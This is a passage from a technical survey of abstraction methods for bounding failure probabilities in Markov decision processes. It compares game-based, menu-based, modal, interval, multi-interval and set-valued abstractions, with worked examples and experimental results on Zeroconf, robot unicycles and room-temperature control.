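The first and last of these values are sound because the two players can imitate any strategy for the concrete MDP. The game records only groups and options, so the players don't know the exact concrete state. But they can choose at random, giving each choice the probability it would have in the concrete system, conditional on everything the game has recorded so far. The game then fails with the same probability as the concrete system. Every failure probability of the concrete MDP is therefore also the result of some pair of strategies in the game, so it lies between the smallest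 and largest such results.

The two middle values need a different argument. In these games, player 2 has a strategy that minimizes the failure probability against the worst player 1 and depends only on the current position. The concrete system can follow this strategy by taking, in each state $s$, the action that player 2 would take if player 1 had picked $s$. It then behaves like the game against a player 1 who always picks the true state. The upper bound holds against every player 1, including this one, so the concrete system's minimum failure probability can't exceed it. The same argument with the inequalities reversed gives the lower bound on the maximum.

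This argument also produces a controller, because it turns player 2's strategy into a strategy for the real system with a guaranteed upper bound on failure probability. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the game this way and adds labels that record which action each option came from. The labels don't change the bounds.

Kattenbelt and colleagues prove the theorem differently. They first show that splitting groups never loosens any of the four bounds. If every state has its own group, player 1 has nothing left to choose, the game is the concrete MDP, and the bounds are exact. The bounds from any coarser grouping must therefore enclose the exact values. A particular split may leave all four bounds unchanged, but in a finite MDP enough splitting always makes them exact. By contrast, *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) shows that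 abstractions with intervals on the probabilities need not become exact even as the groups become infinitely fine.

### What the game adds to a safety claim

When the environment makes the choices, a safety claim needs an upper bound on the maximum failure probability. Both players maximise for that bound, so it is the same whether the choices belong to two players or one. In the worked example, the merged model and the game both give 0.6, although the true maximum is 0.2. To lower the bound, the analyst has to split $s_1$ from $s_2$.

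The game adds a better lower bound, which limits how loose the upper bound can be. Suppose that the second action in $s_1$ led to failure with probability 0.59 instead of 0.2. The merged model would still give bounds of 0.1 and 0.6. The game would give 0.59 and 0.6, so splitting the group could lower the upper bound by at most 0.01. A better lower bound can also show that a system is unacceptable. With the original numbers, the game proves that the maximum failure probability is at least 0.2, which exceeds a risk threshold of 0.15. The merged model's lower bound of 0.1 is too low to prove this.

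When a controller makes the choices, the minimum failure probability is what matters, and here the game does lower the upper bound. It guarantees that a suitable controller keeps the failure probability at or below 0.3, while the best upper bound from the merged model is its maximum, 0.6. With a threshold of 0.35, only the game certifies the system.

The merged model's minimum failure probability of 0.1 is only a lower bound on what the controller can achieve. It comes from an action that is available in $s_1$ but not in $s_2$, and from $s_2$ the system fails with probability at least 0.3 whatever the controller does.

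If the concrete model is a Markov chain, player 2 never has more than one option, so the game is identical to the merged model. The game's bounds for the machine with the technician are therefore still 0 and 1.

### Results on small examples and on Zeroconf

Both papers include a small MDP on which merging and the game give different bounds on the probability of reaching a target.

| Example | True value | Merged model | Game |
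|---|---|---|---|
| Kattenbelt and colleagues, minimum | 0.15 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2006), minimum | 0.789 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.7 to 0.889 |
| Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2006), maximum | 0.947 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.889 to 1 |

In the 2006 example, the game gives an upper bound of 8/9 on the minimum and a lower bound of 8/9 on the maximum, while the merged model can't separate the minimum from the maximum. In the 2010 example, the merged model gives no information about the minimum. The game halves the range, but its upper bound of 0.5 is still more than three times the true value.

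The larger test used Zeroconf, a protocol that lets a device choose its own address when it joins a local network. The device picks an address at random and sends four messages, two seconds apart, to ask whether another device already uses it. If it receives a reply, it starts again with a new address. Messages can get lost, so the device may end up with an address that is already in use. Message delays are nondeterministic.

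In the concrete model, the number of states grows with the number of existing devices and the number of addresses. The abstraction replaces the individual addresses with two kinds, free and in use. It records how many devices a message has yet to reach and how long ago the new device sent it, rather than tracking the message to each device. Kwiatkowska and colleagues chose this grouping by hand and computed the expected time until the new device starts using an address. The theorem holds for expected times as well as probabilities.

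| Devices | Addresses | Concrete states | Abstract states | Minimum time: bounds (exact) | Maximum time: bounds (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 26,121 | 737 | 8.109 to 8.219 (8.157) | 8.123 to 8.305 (8.246) |
| 8 | 32 | 432,185 | 881 | 8.254 to 8.511 (8.338) | 8.287 to 8.711 (8.525) |
| 4 | 64 | 50,377 | 737 | 8.051 to 8.102 (8.073) | 8.057 to 8.142 (8.115) |
| 8 | 64 | 838,905 | 881 | 8.109 to 8.219 (8.145) | 8.123 to 8.305 (8.225) |

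The largest model shrinks by a factor of about 950. Doubling the number of addresses doesn't enlarge the abstraction. The first and last rows have the same bounds but different exact times, apparently because both networks have one address in eight in use and the abstraction leaves out most of the details that distinguish them.

The upper bounds on the maximum are at most 2.2% too high, but this figure makes the abstraction look more precise than it is. The total includes the eight seconds that four messages take at two-second intervals, which any grouping would get right. With eight devices and 32 addresses, the maximum expected delay beyond eight seconds is 0.525 seconds, and the upper bound on it is 0.711 seconds, which is 35% too high.

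The effect is stronger for the failure probability. The 2006 paper reports the probability that the device ends up with a free address. For eight devices and 32 addresses it is 0.99997, with bounds of 0.99985 and 0.9999995, and these look very close together. Subtracting each number from 1 gives the probability that the device does not get a free address:

| | Lower bound | Exact | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
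| Probability of no free address | 0.0000005 | 0.000031 | 0.000146 |

The upper bound is 4.7 times the true value. The protocol meets a risk threshold of one in ten thousand, but this abstraction is too coarse to certify it. Across the ten networks in the paper, the upper bound is between 2.9 and 4.9 times the true probability, and this factor grows with the number of devices.

The prototype built the whole concrete model before shrinking it, so it saved no memory at that stage. Later tools avoid this step. Storm, for example, constructs the game directly from the high-level description of the system, so it can handle models that are too large to build or even infinite. Other methods still use games of this kind as a starting point. The algorithm in *Symbolic Abstraction Refinement* (2026) takes its initial bounds from an unrefined game and then improves them.

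### Whether any abstraction could do better

Wachter and Zhang proved in *Best Probabilistic Transformers* that, for a fixed grouping, the game's bounds are as tight as possible in a precise sense. They used abstract interpretation, a general theory of how to approximate program behaviour soundly.

Suppose a verifier stores one number per group, which is an upper bound for every state in it. The most precise way to carry out one step of value iteration with these numbers is as follows:

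1. Give each concrete state the number of its group.
2. Apply the exact one-step equation to every concrete state.
3. Store the largest result in each group.

No sound method that stores one number per group can give a tighter bound in this step, because the stored number must be a valid bound for every state in the group. For a lower bound, the last step stores the smallest result instead. Wachter and Zhang call such a step the best transformer. They proved that the four one-step equations of the game are exactly the four best transformers. Player 1 picks the largest or smallest result in a group, and player 2 makes the max or min choice inside the concrete equation.

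However, the best possible step doesn't always lead to the best possible bound. In the example of the machine with the technician, the failure probability is 1/6 for a new machine and 1/3 for a worn one, so the lowest upper bound that covers both is 1/3. Suppose the verifier starts with this bound for the group and carries out one more step. A worn machine fails in that step with probability 0.2 and otherwise returns to the group, which gives a new bound of $0.2 + 0.8 \times 1/3 \approx 0.47$. The bound rises because the verifier stores only one number for the group and has to allow for a worn machine, even though the technician always returns a new one, whose failure probability is only 1/6. Further steps raise the bound towards 1, where it gives no information.

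To avoid this without permanently splitting the group, a verifier needs more than one number per group. Magnifying-lens abstraction, a method by de Alfaro and Roy that Kattenbelt and colleagues discuss, processes one group at a time. It keeps a separate value for each concrete state in the group while processing it, then stores only the largest and smallest values. So for a model with $N$ states, the method must hold at least roughly $\sqrt{N}$ values in memory. On the smallest Zeroconf model, it used 131 groups, the largest with 1,005 states, whereas the game reached the same precision with 699 abstract states in total.

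In *Modal Stochastic Games*, Katoen and Sher mention another option from their earlier work, which is to relate the abstract model to probability distributions over concrete states instead of to individual states. This could give tighter bounds than the game.

### Cheaper games

The game can become large. Verifiers usually build it from a program, which is a list of commands, each with a condition for when it is available and a set of random updates. The verifier must find which combinations of options occur together in some concrete state. If a group has ten commands and each can have either of two effects depending on the state, there may be $2^{10} = 1024$ combinations.

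Menu-based abstraction, which Wachter and Zhang introduced as parallel abstraction, avoids this by reversing the order of the moves. The player who makes the system's choices moves first and picks a command from a menu with one entry per command. The other player then picks a state in the group, which determines the command's effect. In a small program by Wachter and Zhang, one command can lead to three different groups and another is available only in some states. The game needs six sets of options for this program, while the menu needs two entries. The verifier can also analyse each command on its own, so building the menu takes no more calls to its logic solver than building the merged model.

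The price is precision. Suppose that one of two pumps is broken and an operator, who knows which, decides what to run. The failure probabilities are:

| Broken pump | Run left | Run right | Run both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If the abstraction groups the two states together, the operator in the game can still choose a command after learning which pump is broken. The operator runs the right pump in the first state and the left pump in the second, so the minimum failure probability is at most 0.2. In the menu version, the operator must choose a command before the other player decides which pump is broken. The worst-case failure probabilities for the three commands are then 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, so the operator runs both pumps and the upper bound on the minimum rises to 0.3.

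The game's bound of 0.2 would not apply to an operator who can't tell which pump is broken. In this example, that operator could still rely on the bound of 0.3, because running both pumps is equally risky in either state.

A menu also needs a rule for commands that are available in only some of the states. Wachter and Zhang add an outcome for unavailable commands. This outcome counts as failure in the bounds on the minimum and as safe in the bounds on the maximum. Without it, the method would be unsound. In one of their examples, one state reaches the target with certainty, while another has an additional command that lowers the probability to 0.5. A menu without the added outcome would give 0.5 as an upper bound on the minimum for both states, even though the first state's minimum is 1.

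Wachter and Zhang proved that the menu's lower bound on the minimum and upper bound on the maximum are always as tight as the game's. The menu's other two bounds can be looser. *On Abstraction of Probabilistic Systems*, by Dehnert, Gebler and colleagues, compares the constructions on a program with three commands and a true minimum of 0.2. With the same grouping, the game gives bounds of 0 and 0.2 on the minimum, while the menu and the merged model both give 0 and 1. However, any finite grouping can be split into a finer one on which the menu is at least as precise as the game is on the original.

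Menu-based abstractions have also proved easier to extend. *MeGARA* (Braitling, Ferrer Fioriti and colleagues, 2014) uses them for continuous-time models because they are simpler to implement than game-based abstractions and can have exponentially fewer transitions. It uses the original game construction for states in which the system waits for a random time, because those states have no commands to list.

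Modal stochastic games, the subject of Katoen and Sher's paper, save space in a different way, by letting one entry in the abstraction stand for several different sets of options. An option is required if every state behind the entry has it, and possible if only some do. When the players have opposing goals, the player who makes the system's choices may use only the required options. When they have the same goal, that player may also use the possible ones. In the pump example, an entry for both states has only one required option, running both pumps, because that is the only action with the same probabilities in each state.

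The constructions then compare as follows:

| Abstraction of the two pump states | Bounds on the minimum | Bounds on the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Merged model | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Game | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Menu | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Modal game with one entry for both states | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.6 |

A modal game is no larger than the ordinary game on the same grouping, but its bounds are never tighter. In one example from Katoen and Sher, it has 17 transitions instead of 26, and its lower bound on a maximum is 0.5 instead of 0.75. They also give a procedure that splits entries only where this could affect the bounds. When it finishes, the modal game is exactly as precise as the ordinary game and still no larger. The reduction in size may be slight, as in a second example where the modal game ends with 11 transitions instead of 12. Katoen and Sher had not implemented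 the method, so their paper does not show whether the smaller models make up for the extra rounds of splitting.

All four constructions give the same upper bound on the maximum, 0.6. They would agree with other numbers too, because both players maximise in that calculation and can use every option in the group. To show that a system is safe whatever its environment does, the construction that needs the least computation is therefore as good as the one that needs the most on the same grouping, and an analyst gains more from finer groups than from a more precise game. The more precise constructions are useful when the analyst is designing a controller, trying to prove that a system is unacceptable, or deciding whether and where to split groups further.

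Wachter and Zhang's experiments show how much that last use can matter. They compared two versions of their tool PASS on eight maximum-probability problems, mostly from network protocols. The old version used merged models and the new one used menus, and both split groups automatically.

| Result | Old version (merged) | New version (menu) |
|---|---|---|
| Both bounds within $10^{-6}$ of each other | 3 | 8 |
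| Correct upper bound, lower bound of 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Upper bound 45% too high, lower bound 90% too low | 1 | 0 |

The old version found the right upper bound on seven of the eight problems, but on four of those its lower bound gave no indication that the upper bound was right. The new version was also faster on seven of the eight. Wachter and Zhang attribute the speedup to having both bounds, which let the tool concentrate on the parts of the model where the bounds were still far apart.

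## Interval abstractions and the impossible behaviour they admit

A game abstraction lists every distinct set of options in a group of states. When the state is continuous, such as a position or a temperature, a group is a region where nearly every point has its own transition probabilities, so the list could be infinite. Interval abstractions instead record only the smallest and largest probabilities of moving from a point in one region to another region. They are finite and quick to solve, but their upper bound on the maximum failure probability can be higher than that of a game abstraction with the same grouping.

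### Intervals in place of probabilities

An interval Markov chain has a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability instead of a single number. An interval MDP (IMDP) has such limits for each action's transition probabilities. A distribution over next states is feasible if every probability lies within its limits and the probabilities add up to 1. A feasible distribution exists only if the lower limits add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1.

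Verifiers then imagine an adversary who chooses exact transition probabilities within the intervals. In the version described in *Approximate Abstractions of Markov Chains with Interval Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Zacchia Lun, Wheatley and colleagues, 2018), the adversary picks a feasible distribution each time the system visits a state, and the next state is drawn at random from that distribution.

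Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, explain how to obtain the intervals for a continuous system. Divide the safe part of the space into regions and treat the unsafe part as one more region. Let $T(t \mid x, a)$ be the probability of landing in region $t$ from the point $x$ under action $a$. The interval for moving from region $s$ to region $t$ is

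$$\Big[\min_{x \in s} T(t \mid x, a),\ \max_{x \in s} T(t \mid x, a)\Big].$$

The true distribution at every point of $s$ is feasible, so the worst feasible behaviour is at least as bad as the worst real behaviour, and the bound is sound.

The same recipe works for finite groups. Take the machine that can run fast or slow, and suppose that there are now two of them, one permanently set to fast and the other permanently set to slow. Merging their "running" states gives these intervals:

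| Next state | Fast machine | Slow machine | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Running | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.90 |
| Finished | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.40 |

### Finding the worst distribution by sorting

Value iteration on an IMDP needs the worst feasible distribution for every state and action in every round. Let $\Gamma_{s,a}$ be the set of feasible distributions. If a controller picks the action, the one-step equation for the upper bound is

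$$x_s = \min_{a}\ \max_{\gamma \in \Gamma_{s,a}}\ \sum_{t} \gamma(t)\, x_t.$$

The inner maximum is a linear program, so one of the corners of $\Gamma_{s,a}$ attains it. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* gives a family of examples in which the number of corners grows exponentially, so trying them all is impractical. With 21 possible next states, each with a probability between 1/22 and 3/22, there are almost 3.9 million corners.

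Sorting finds the right corner directly:

1. Give every next state its lower limit.
2. Sort the next states by their current failure value, highest first.
3. Hand out the remaining probability in that order, filling each state to its upper limit before going on to the next.

For the merged machines, the failure value of "running" after one round is 0.10. The second round goes as follows:

| Next state | Failure value | Lower limit | Added | Worst distribution |
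|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Running | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Finished | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The lower limits sum to 0.60, which leaves 0.40 to assign. "Failed" gets 0.05, which brings it to its upper limit, and "running" gets the rest. The new value is $0.10 + 0.85 \times 0.10 = 0.185$. Reversing the order in step 2 gives the lower bound.

*IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) credits the procedure to Givan, Leach and Dean (2000) and describes a software package for these models, which runs the procedure in parallel on graphics processors. The sorting order can change between rounds as the values change, but *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that the iteration still converges to the correct lower and upper bounds over all MDPs that fit the intervals.

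### Two sources of slack

The worst distribution in the last table belongs to neither machine. It fails as often as the fast one and finishes as rarely as the slow one. Repeating it in every round gives a much higher failure probability than either machine has:

| | Failure within 5 cycles | Failure ever |
|---|---|---|
| The worse of the two real machines | 0.205 | 0.500 |
| Adversary picks fast or slow afresh in each cycle | 0.245 | 0.500 |
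| Adversary picks any distribution within the intervals | 0.371 | 0.667 |

The jump from the second row to the third comes from treating the intervals as independent. The fast machine has both a high chance of failing and a high chance of finishing, but the intervals don't record this link, so the adversary can combine the worst feature of each machine. The resulting distribution is spurious because no concrete state or mixture of concrete states produces it.

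Laurenti and Lahijanian prove the general inequality behind this. For any values $x_t$, the worst feasible distribution is at least as bad as the worst single point:

$$\max_{\gamma \in \Gamma_{s,a}} \sum_t \gamma(t)\, x_t \ \ge\ \max_{x \in s} \sum_t T(t \mid x, a)\, x_t.$$

The right-hand side has no spurious distributions, but it requires a search over every point in a region. Laurenti and Lahijanian note that this search has an exact solution when the transition probabilities are convex or concave functions of the point, but is infeasible in general. The intervals replace the search with a problem that can be solved by sorting.

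The jump from the first row to the second has a different cause. The abstraction doesn't record which machine is running, so the adversary can switch from slow to fast for the last two cycles, though neither real machine can change its setting. With no limit on the number of cycles, switching doesn't raise the bound here, because the worst strategy is to run slow in every cycle, as the slow machine does.

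It can still make the bound much looser in other models. In the earlier technician example, it raises the upper bound from 1/6 to 1. With intervals, the merged group's probability of finishing lies between 0 and 0.5, so the adversary can choose 0 and remove the transition altogether. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* calls an IMDP stable if the adversary can never remove a transition this way, which means that every transition has either a positive lower limit or an upper limit of zero. For stable IMDPs, deciding which outcomes are certain or impossible is no harder than for ordinary MDPs.

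### Intervals from noise cells

Even the smallest and largest transition probabilities can be hard to compute. For Gaussian noise that acts independently on each coordinate, the usual shortcut finds the worst point for each coordinate separately and multiplies the resulting probabilities. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, note that this widens the intervals, because the same point may not be worst for every coordinate.

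Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning*, use a method that works for almost any kind of noise. They divide the possible values of the noise into noise cells. For each region $s$, action $a$ and noise cell $c$, they compute the reachable set $R(s,a,c)$, which contains every point where the system can land if it starts in $s$ and the noise falls in $c$. Some noise cells send every point of $s$ into the target region $t$, and others send only some points there. Adding up their probabilities gives

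$$\sum_{c:\, R(s,a,c) \subseteq t} P(c)\ \le\ T(t \mid x, a)\ \le \sum_{c:\, R(s,a,c) \cap t \ne \emptyset} P(c).$$

For example, suppose that a quantity between 1.0 and 1.1 is multiplied by noise that is uniform between 0.9 and 1.1, and the target is the range from 1.0 to 1.2. Noise between 1.0 and 1.091, which has probability 0.45, takes every starting value into the target. Noise above 0.909, which has probability 0.95, takes at least one starting value there. The probability interval is therefore 0.45 to 0.95, somewhat wider than the exact one, 0.50 to 0.92. Dividing the noise at these values gives the best possible cells for this target, and badly chosen cells can give an interval from 0 to 1.

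The extra width is sometimes negligible. On a linear system with truncated Gaussian noise, Skovbekk and colleagues compared their bounds with those of a method designed for such systems. The certified success probabilities differed by 0.0008 on average and by at most 0.02.

The lower limits are more fragile, because a reachable set must fit entirely inside a region to count towards that region's lower limit. If the regions are small, this rarely happens, and most lower limits are zero. Gracia, Laurenti and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances*, show how this can make a bound vacuous when the noise distribution has to be estimated from samples. Each interval then needs a statistical margin $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(2/\beta)/(2N)}$, where $N$ is the number of samples and $\beta$ is the accepted chance that the interval is wrong.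 The upper limit for every region, however far away, is therefore at least $\epsilon$.

The certified quantity is the probability of reaching a goal, so value iteration starts from 0 everywhere except in the goal. If enough regions still have the value 0, the adversary can assign all the probability to them, $\epsilon$ to each, and the value never rises. With a million samples and $\beta = 10^{-6}$, the margin $\epsilon$ is about 0.0027, so about 370 such regions are enough. A finer grid makes the problem worse because it has more regions. In the paper's test on a unicycle (a simple model of a wheeled robot), the certified probability was zero over much of the map with a million samples, and using ten million made almost no difference.

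### Why splitting a region can raise the bound

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example in which the spurious distributions are easy to see. When the system starts in region 1, the noise falls into one of five cells, each with probability 1/5. Noise cell *i* takes the system to region *i* or *i* + 1, depending on the exact starting point and the exact noise.

No reachable set fits inside a single region, so every lower limit is zero. Regions 1 and 6 can each receive probability from one noise cell, and the others from two:

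| Next region | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| A feasible distribution | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distribution in the last row is spurious. Noise cell 5 always leads to region 5 or 6, so those two regions must together receive a probability of at least 1/5. If regions 2 and 3 are unsafe, the IMDP gives an upper bound of 4/5 on the probability of failing in one step. But only noise cells 1, 2 and 3 can lead to either region, so the probability is at most 3/5. The IMDP's bound is higher because it counts noise cell 2 twice, once for each region.

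In this one-step case, the analyst could avoid the error by merging the two unsafe regions. Merging doesn't help when the regions have different failure probabilities. Suppose the system later fails with probability 0.5 from region 2, with probability 0.4 from region 3 and never from the others. The IMDP's bound is then $\tfrac25 \times 0.5 + \tfrac25 \times 0.4 = 0.36$. The highest failure probability the noise cells allow is 0.28, which comes from sending noise cells 1 and 2 to region 2 and noise cell 3 to region 3.

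Double counting also explains how a finer partition can produce a looser bound, which *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* warns about. Suppose only region 3 is unsafe. Two noise cells can reach it, so the IMDP's bound is 2/5, which is the best these noise cells allow. If region 3 is split in two and both noise cells can reach either half, each half has an upper limit of 2/5. The bound on reaching one or the other then rises to 4/5, which can't happen in the game abstraction.

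### Limits on clusters of regions

One way to exclude spurious distributions is to add limits on clusters, which are sets of several regions. A reachable set that doesn't fit into one region may fit into a cluster, which then has a positive lower limit.

Skovbekk and colleagues first used clusters to improve bounds after the main calculation. Their algorithm merges some of a region's successors into one cluster, recomputes the limits and keeps the new bound if it is better. On a linear system learned from data, this raised the certified success probability in eight regions by an average of 10 percentage points without splitting any regions.

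Gracia and colleagues group the regions into non-overlapping clusters and limit the probability of reaching each cluster, in addition to the usual limits for each region. This abstraction was later named a two-layer IMDP. They also require most of the probability to stay among the regions that typical noise can reach, which stops the adversary from spreading it across all regions. A modified sorting algorithm still finds the worst distribution without a general linear programming solver.

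The two-layer model's weakness is that its clusters can't overlap, while reachable sets often do. In the example, the natural coarse layer has the clusters {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Regions 5 and 6 must now receive at least 1/5 together, which rules out the spurious distribution in the table. But the adversary can put 2/5 on region 2, 2/5 on region 3 and 1/5 on region 6, so the bound is still 4/5. This distribution is also spurious, because noise cell 4 always leads to region 4 or 5.

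Gracia and Lahijanian therefore introduce multi-interval MDPs, in which clusters can overlap and have any shape. A sensible choice is one cluster per reachable set, containing all the regions that the set touches. The cluster {2, 3} then has an upper limit of 3/5, which lowers the bound to 3/5. But sorting doesn't work when clusters overlap, so the verifier has to solve a linear program for every region and action in every round.

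### Set-valued MDPs

A set-valued MDP (SMDP) has no intervals at all. The system moves to a cluster with a fixed probability, and the adversary then picks the region within the cluster. There is one cluster $q_{s,a,c}$ for each noise cell $c$. It contains the regions that the reachable set touches, and its probability is simply $P(c)$. The one-step equation becomes

$$x_s = \min_a \sum_c P(c) \max_{t \in q_{s,a,c}} x_t.$$

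The verifier only has to find the largest value in each cluster and take a weighted average. In the example, the adversary can send noise cells 1, 2 and 3 to unsafe regions but cannot do so for cells 4 and 5, so the bound is 3/5.

Soundness requires a slightly more general definition, because noise values in a single noise cell may lead from the same starting point to different regions. Gracia and Lahijanian therefore let the adversary pick any distribution within the cluster. They prove that putting all the probability on the worst region is always optimal for the adversary, so the simple equation is correct.

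The idea comes from a 2007 model for automated planning by Trevizan, Cozman and de Barros. *Planning with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses such models for robots that work with people, where errors in the robot's movements have known probabilities but human behaviour does not. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) applies a similar construction to random quantities such as delays. For instance, it replaces a value that is uniform between 0 and 5 with a fair random choice between the ranges 0 to 2.5 and 2.5 to 5, followed by a nondeterministic choice of the exact value within that range.

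Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, for the same regions and noise cells, every distribution that the SMDP allows is also feasible in the multi-interval MDP, whatever clusters the latter uses. To see why, take any cluster of regions and look at one noise cell at a time:

- If the reachable set lies inside the cluster, the SMDP puts the full probability $P(c)$ there, and the lower and upper limits both include it.
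- If the reachable set doesn't touch the cluster, the SMDP puts nothing there, and neither limit includes it.
- If it lies partly inside, the SMDP puts somewhere between 0 and $P(c)$ there. Only the upper limit includes $P(c)$.

Summing over the noise cells shows that the total stays within both limits. The multi-interval MDP's adversary therefore has every option that the SMDP's adversary has, so in every round of value iteration the SMDP's upper bound is at least as low and its lower bound at least as high. The result also covers IMDPs and two-layer IMDPs, which are special cases of multi-interval MDPs.

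The advantage can be strict even over a multi-interval MDP with one cluster per reachable set. It shows when region 3 is split in half:

| Upper bound on failure in one step | Region 3 unsafe | The same, with region 3 split in half | Regions 2 and 3 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDP | 2/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Two-layer IMDP | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| Multi-interval MDP | 2/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| SMDP | 2/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |

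After the split, regions 4 and 5 together must receive at least 1/5, and so must regions 5 and 6. The multi-interval adversary can meet both requirements by putting 1/5 on region 5. In the SMDP, noise cells 4 and 5 each contribute a separate 1/5, so 2/5 must go to these three regions.

The theorem assumes that the intervals come from the same noise cells as the SMDP. It doesn't cover intervals computed from the exact smallest and largest probabilities, which can contain information that the noise cells lack. With a single noise cell, for example, the SMDP's adversary can send the system to any reachable region with certainty, while exact intervals might still exclude that. The SMDP allows some impossible behaviour because its adversary chooses separately for each noise cell, as if the system could start at the left edge of the region for one cell and at the right edge for another. Like an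 IMDP, the SMDP also discards the position within the region after every step.

### How much the choice of abstraction matters

Gracia and Lahijanian compared the four abstractions on three systems. Two are unicycles that have to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe areas. One has linear dynamics and two state variables, and the other has nonlinear dynamics, friction and three state variables. For each unicycle, they computed a separate controller from each abstraction. In the third system, a given controller regulates the temperature of several rooms, and they used the abstractions to assess whether the temperatures stay in the safe range for 15 steps.

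All four methods used the same regions and noise cells and ran in MATLAB on a single processor thread. For 100 randomly selected starting regions, Gracia and Lahijanian recorded the certified lower bound on the probability of success and simulated 1,000 runs from each. These are the averages for the nonlinear unicycle with 27,001 regions:

| Noise cells | Abstraction | Certified success | Simulated success | Total time (minutes) | Memory (GB) |
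|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | IMDP | 0.048 | 0.866 | 7.5 | 0.63 |
| 37 | Two-layer IMDP | 0.050 | 0.868 | 19.7 | 0.63 |
| 37 | Multi-interval MDP | 0.218 | 0.910 | 359.5 | 1.23 |
| 37 | SMDP | 0.411 | 0.913 | 11.9 | 0.49 |
| 65 | IMDP | 0.243 | 0.874 | 9.4 | 0.59 |
| 65 | SMDP | 0.605 | 0.910 | 16.6 | 0.71 |
| 101 | IMDP | 0.479 | 0.880 | 13.3 | 0.55 |
| 101 | SMDP | 0.707 | 0.909 | 27.9 | 0.96 |

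If failure means not reaching the goal safely, the first row gives a lower bound of 0.024 and an upper bound of 0.952 on a failure probability of about 0.134. The upper bound was the looser of the two across the experiments, and it is the one that matters for a safety claim. With the same 37 noise cells, the SMDP lowers the upper bound to 0.589. Its controller also fails less often in simulation, with probability about 0.087, because the IMDP's controller guards against behaviour that can't occur.

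Finer noise cells help both methods. The IMDP with 101 noise cells certifies more than the SMDP with 37 and takes only slightly longer, so the IMDP can make up part of the SMDP's advantage with more computing time. But the SMDP with 65 noise cells takes only about three minutes longer than that IMDP and certifies 0.605 instead of 0.479. The two-layer model barely improved on the IMDP here, and the multi-interval MDP reached the six-hour limit with both 65 and 101 noise cells.

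On the linear unicycle, with 145 noise cells, the IMDP and SMDP results differ most when the regions are coarse. With 901 regions, the certified success probability is 0.645 for the IMDP and 0.923 for the SMDP, while both controllers succeed in over 99% of simulated runs. With 5,626 regions, the certified probabilities are 0.957 and 0.984. Increasing the number of regions from 2,026 to 3,601 left the IMDP's average gap between the bounds unchanged at 0.064 but reduced the SMDP's from 0.033 to 0.027.

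In the temperature experiments, Gracia and Lahijanian increased the number of dimensions but kept the resolution at 12 temperature intervals and 4 noise intervals per room. The simulated probability of staying safe was 1.000 to three decimal places in every case.

| Rooms | Regions | Noise cells | Failure bound, IMDP | Failure bound, multi-interval MDP | Failure bound, SMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
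| 2 | 145 | 17 | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 1,729 | 65 | 0.072 | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 20,737 | 257 | 0.143 | 0.106 | 0.025 |

The IMDP's bound rises more than fivefold from two rooms to four, while the SMDP's slightly more than doubles. The IMDP's average bound meets a risk threshold of 0.05 only for two rooms, while the SMDP's meets it for all three sizes. These are averages over starting regions, so the bound for a particular start can be higher.

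The SMDP's better bound for four rooms took 7.4 minutes and 0.54 GB to compute, compared with 1.9 minutes and 0.20 GB for the IMDP. The multi-interval MDP took two and a half hours. An SMDP stores a list of regions for every noise cell, and in higher dimensions these lists overlap more, so the same region appears in many of them. An IMDP stores each possible next region once, with lower and upper limits on its probability. In low dimensions the SMDP can be faster and use less memory, because it needs only one probability per noise cell and no sorting. On the linear unicycle with 5,626 regions, it took 5.1 minutes and 0.21 GB, compared with 19.3 minutes and 0.58 GB for the IMDP.

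Part of the time difference comes from the software. Fast, specialised programs exist for IMDPs, but Gracia and Lahijanian knew of none for the other three models. They also suggest that multi-interval MDPs may be preferable when the system must be learned from data, because an SMDP needs an exact probability for each noise cell and samples provide only a range.

The best upper bound on failure probability for the nonlinear unicycle is 0.293, more than three times the simulated value of 0.091. Better intervals can't reduce this gap, because the SMDP doesn't use intervals. It still allows a new choice of position within the region at every step, and a different choice for each noise cell. Only smaller regions and noise cells reduce this freedom.

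## Refining an abstraction until the bounds are close

Smaller groups tighten the bounds, but splitting every group soon brings back the large model that the analyst wanted to avoid. Analysts also rarely know in advance which differences between states matter for failure. Kattenbelt and colleagues leave the choice to a program, which starts with very few groups and repeats four steps:

1. Build the game for the current groups.
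2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the failure probability.
3. Stop if the gap is below a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise split some groups and return to step 1.

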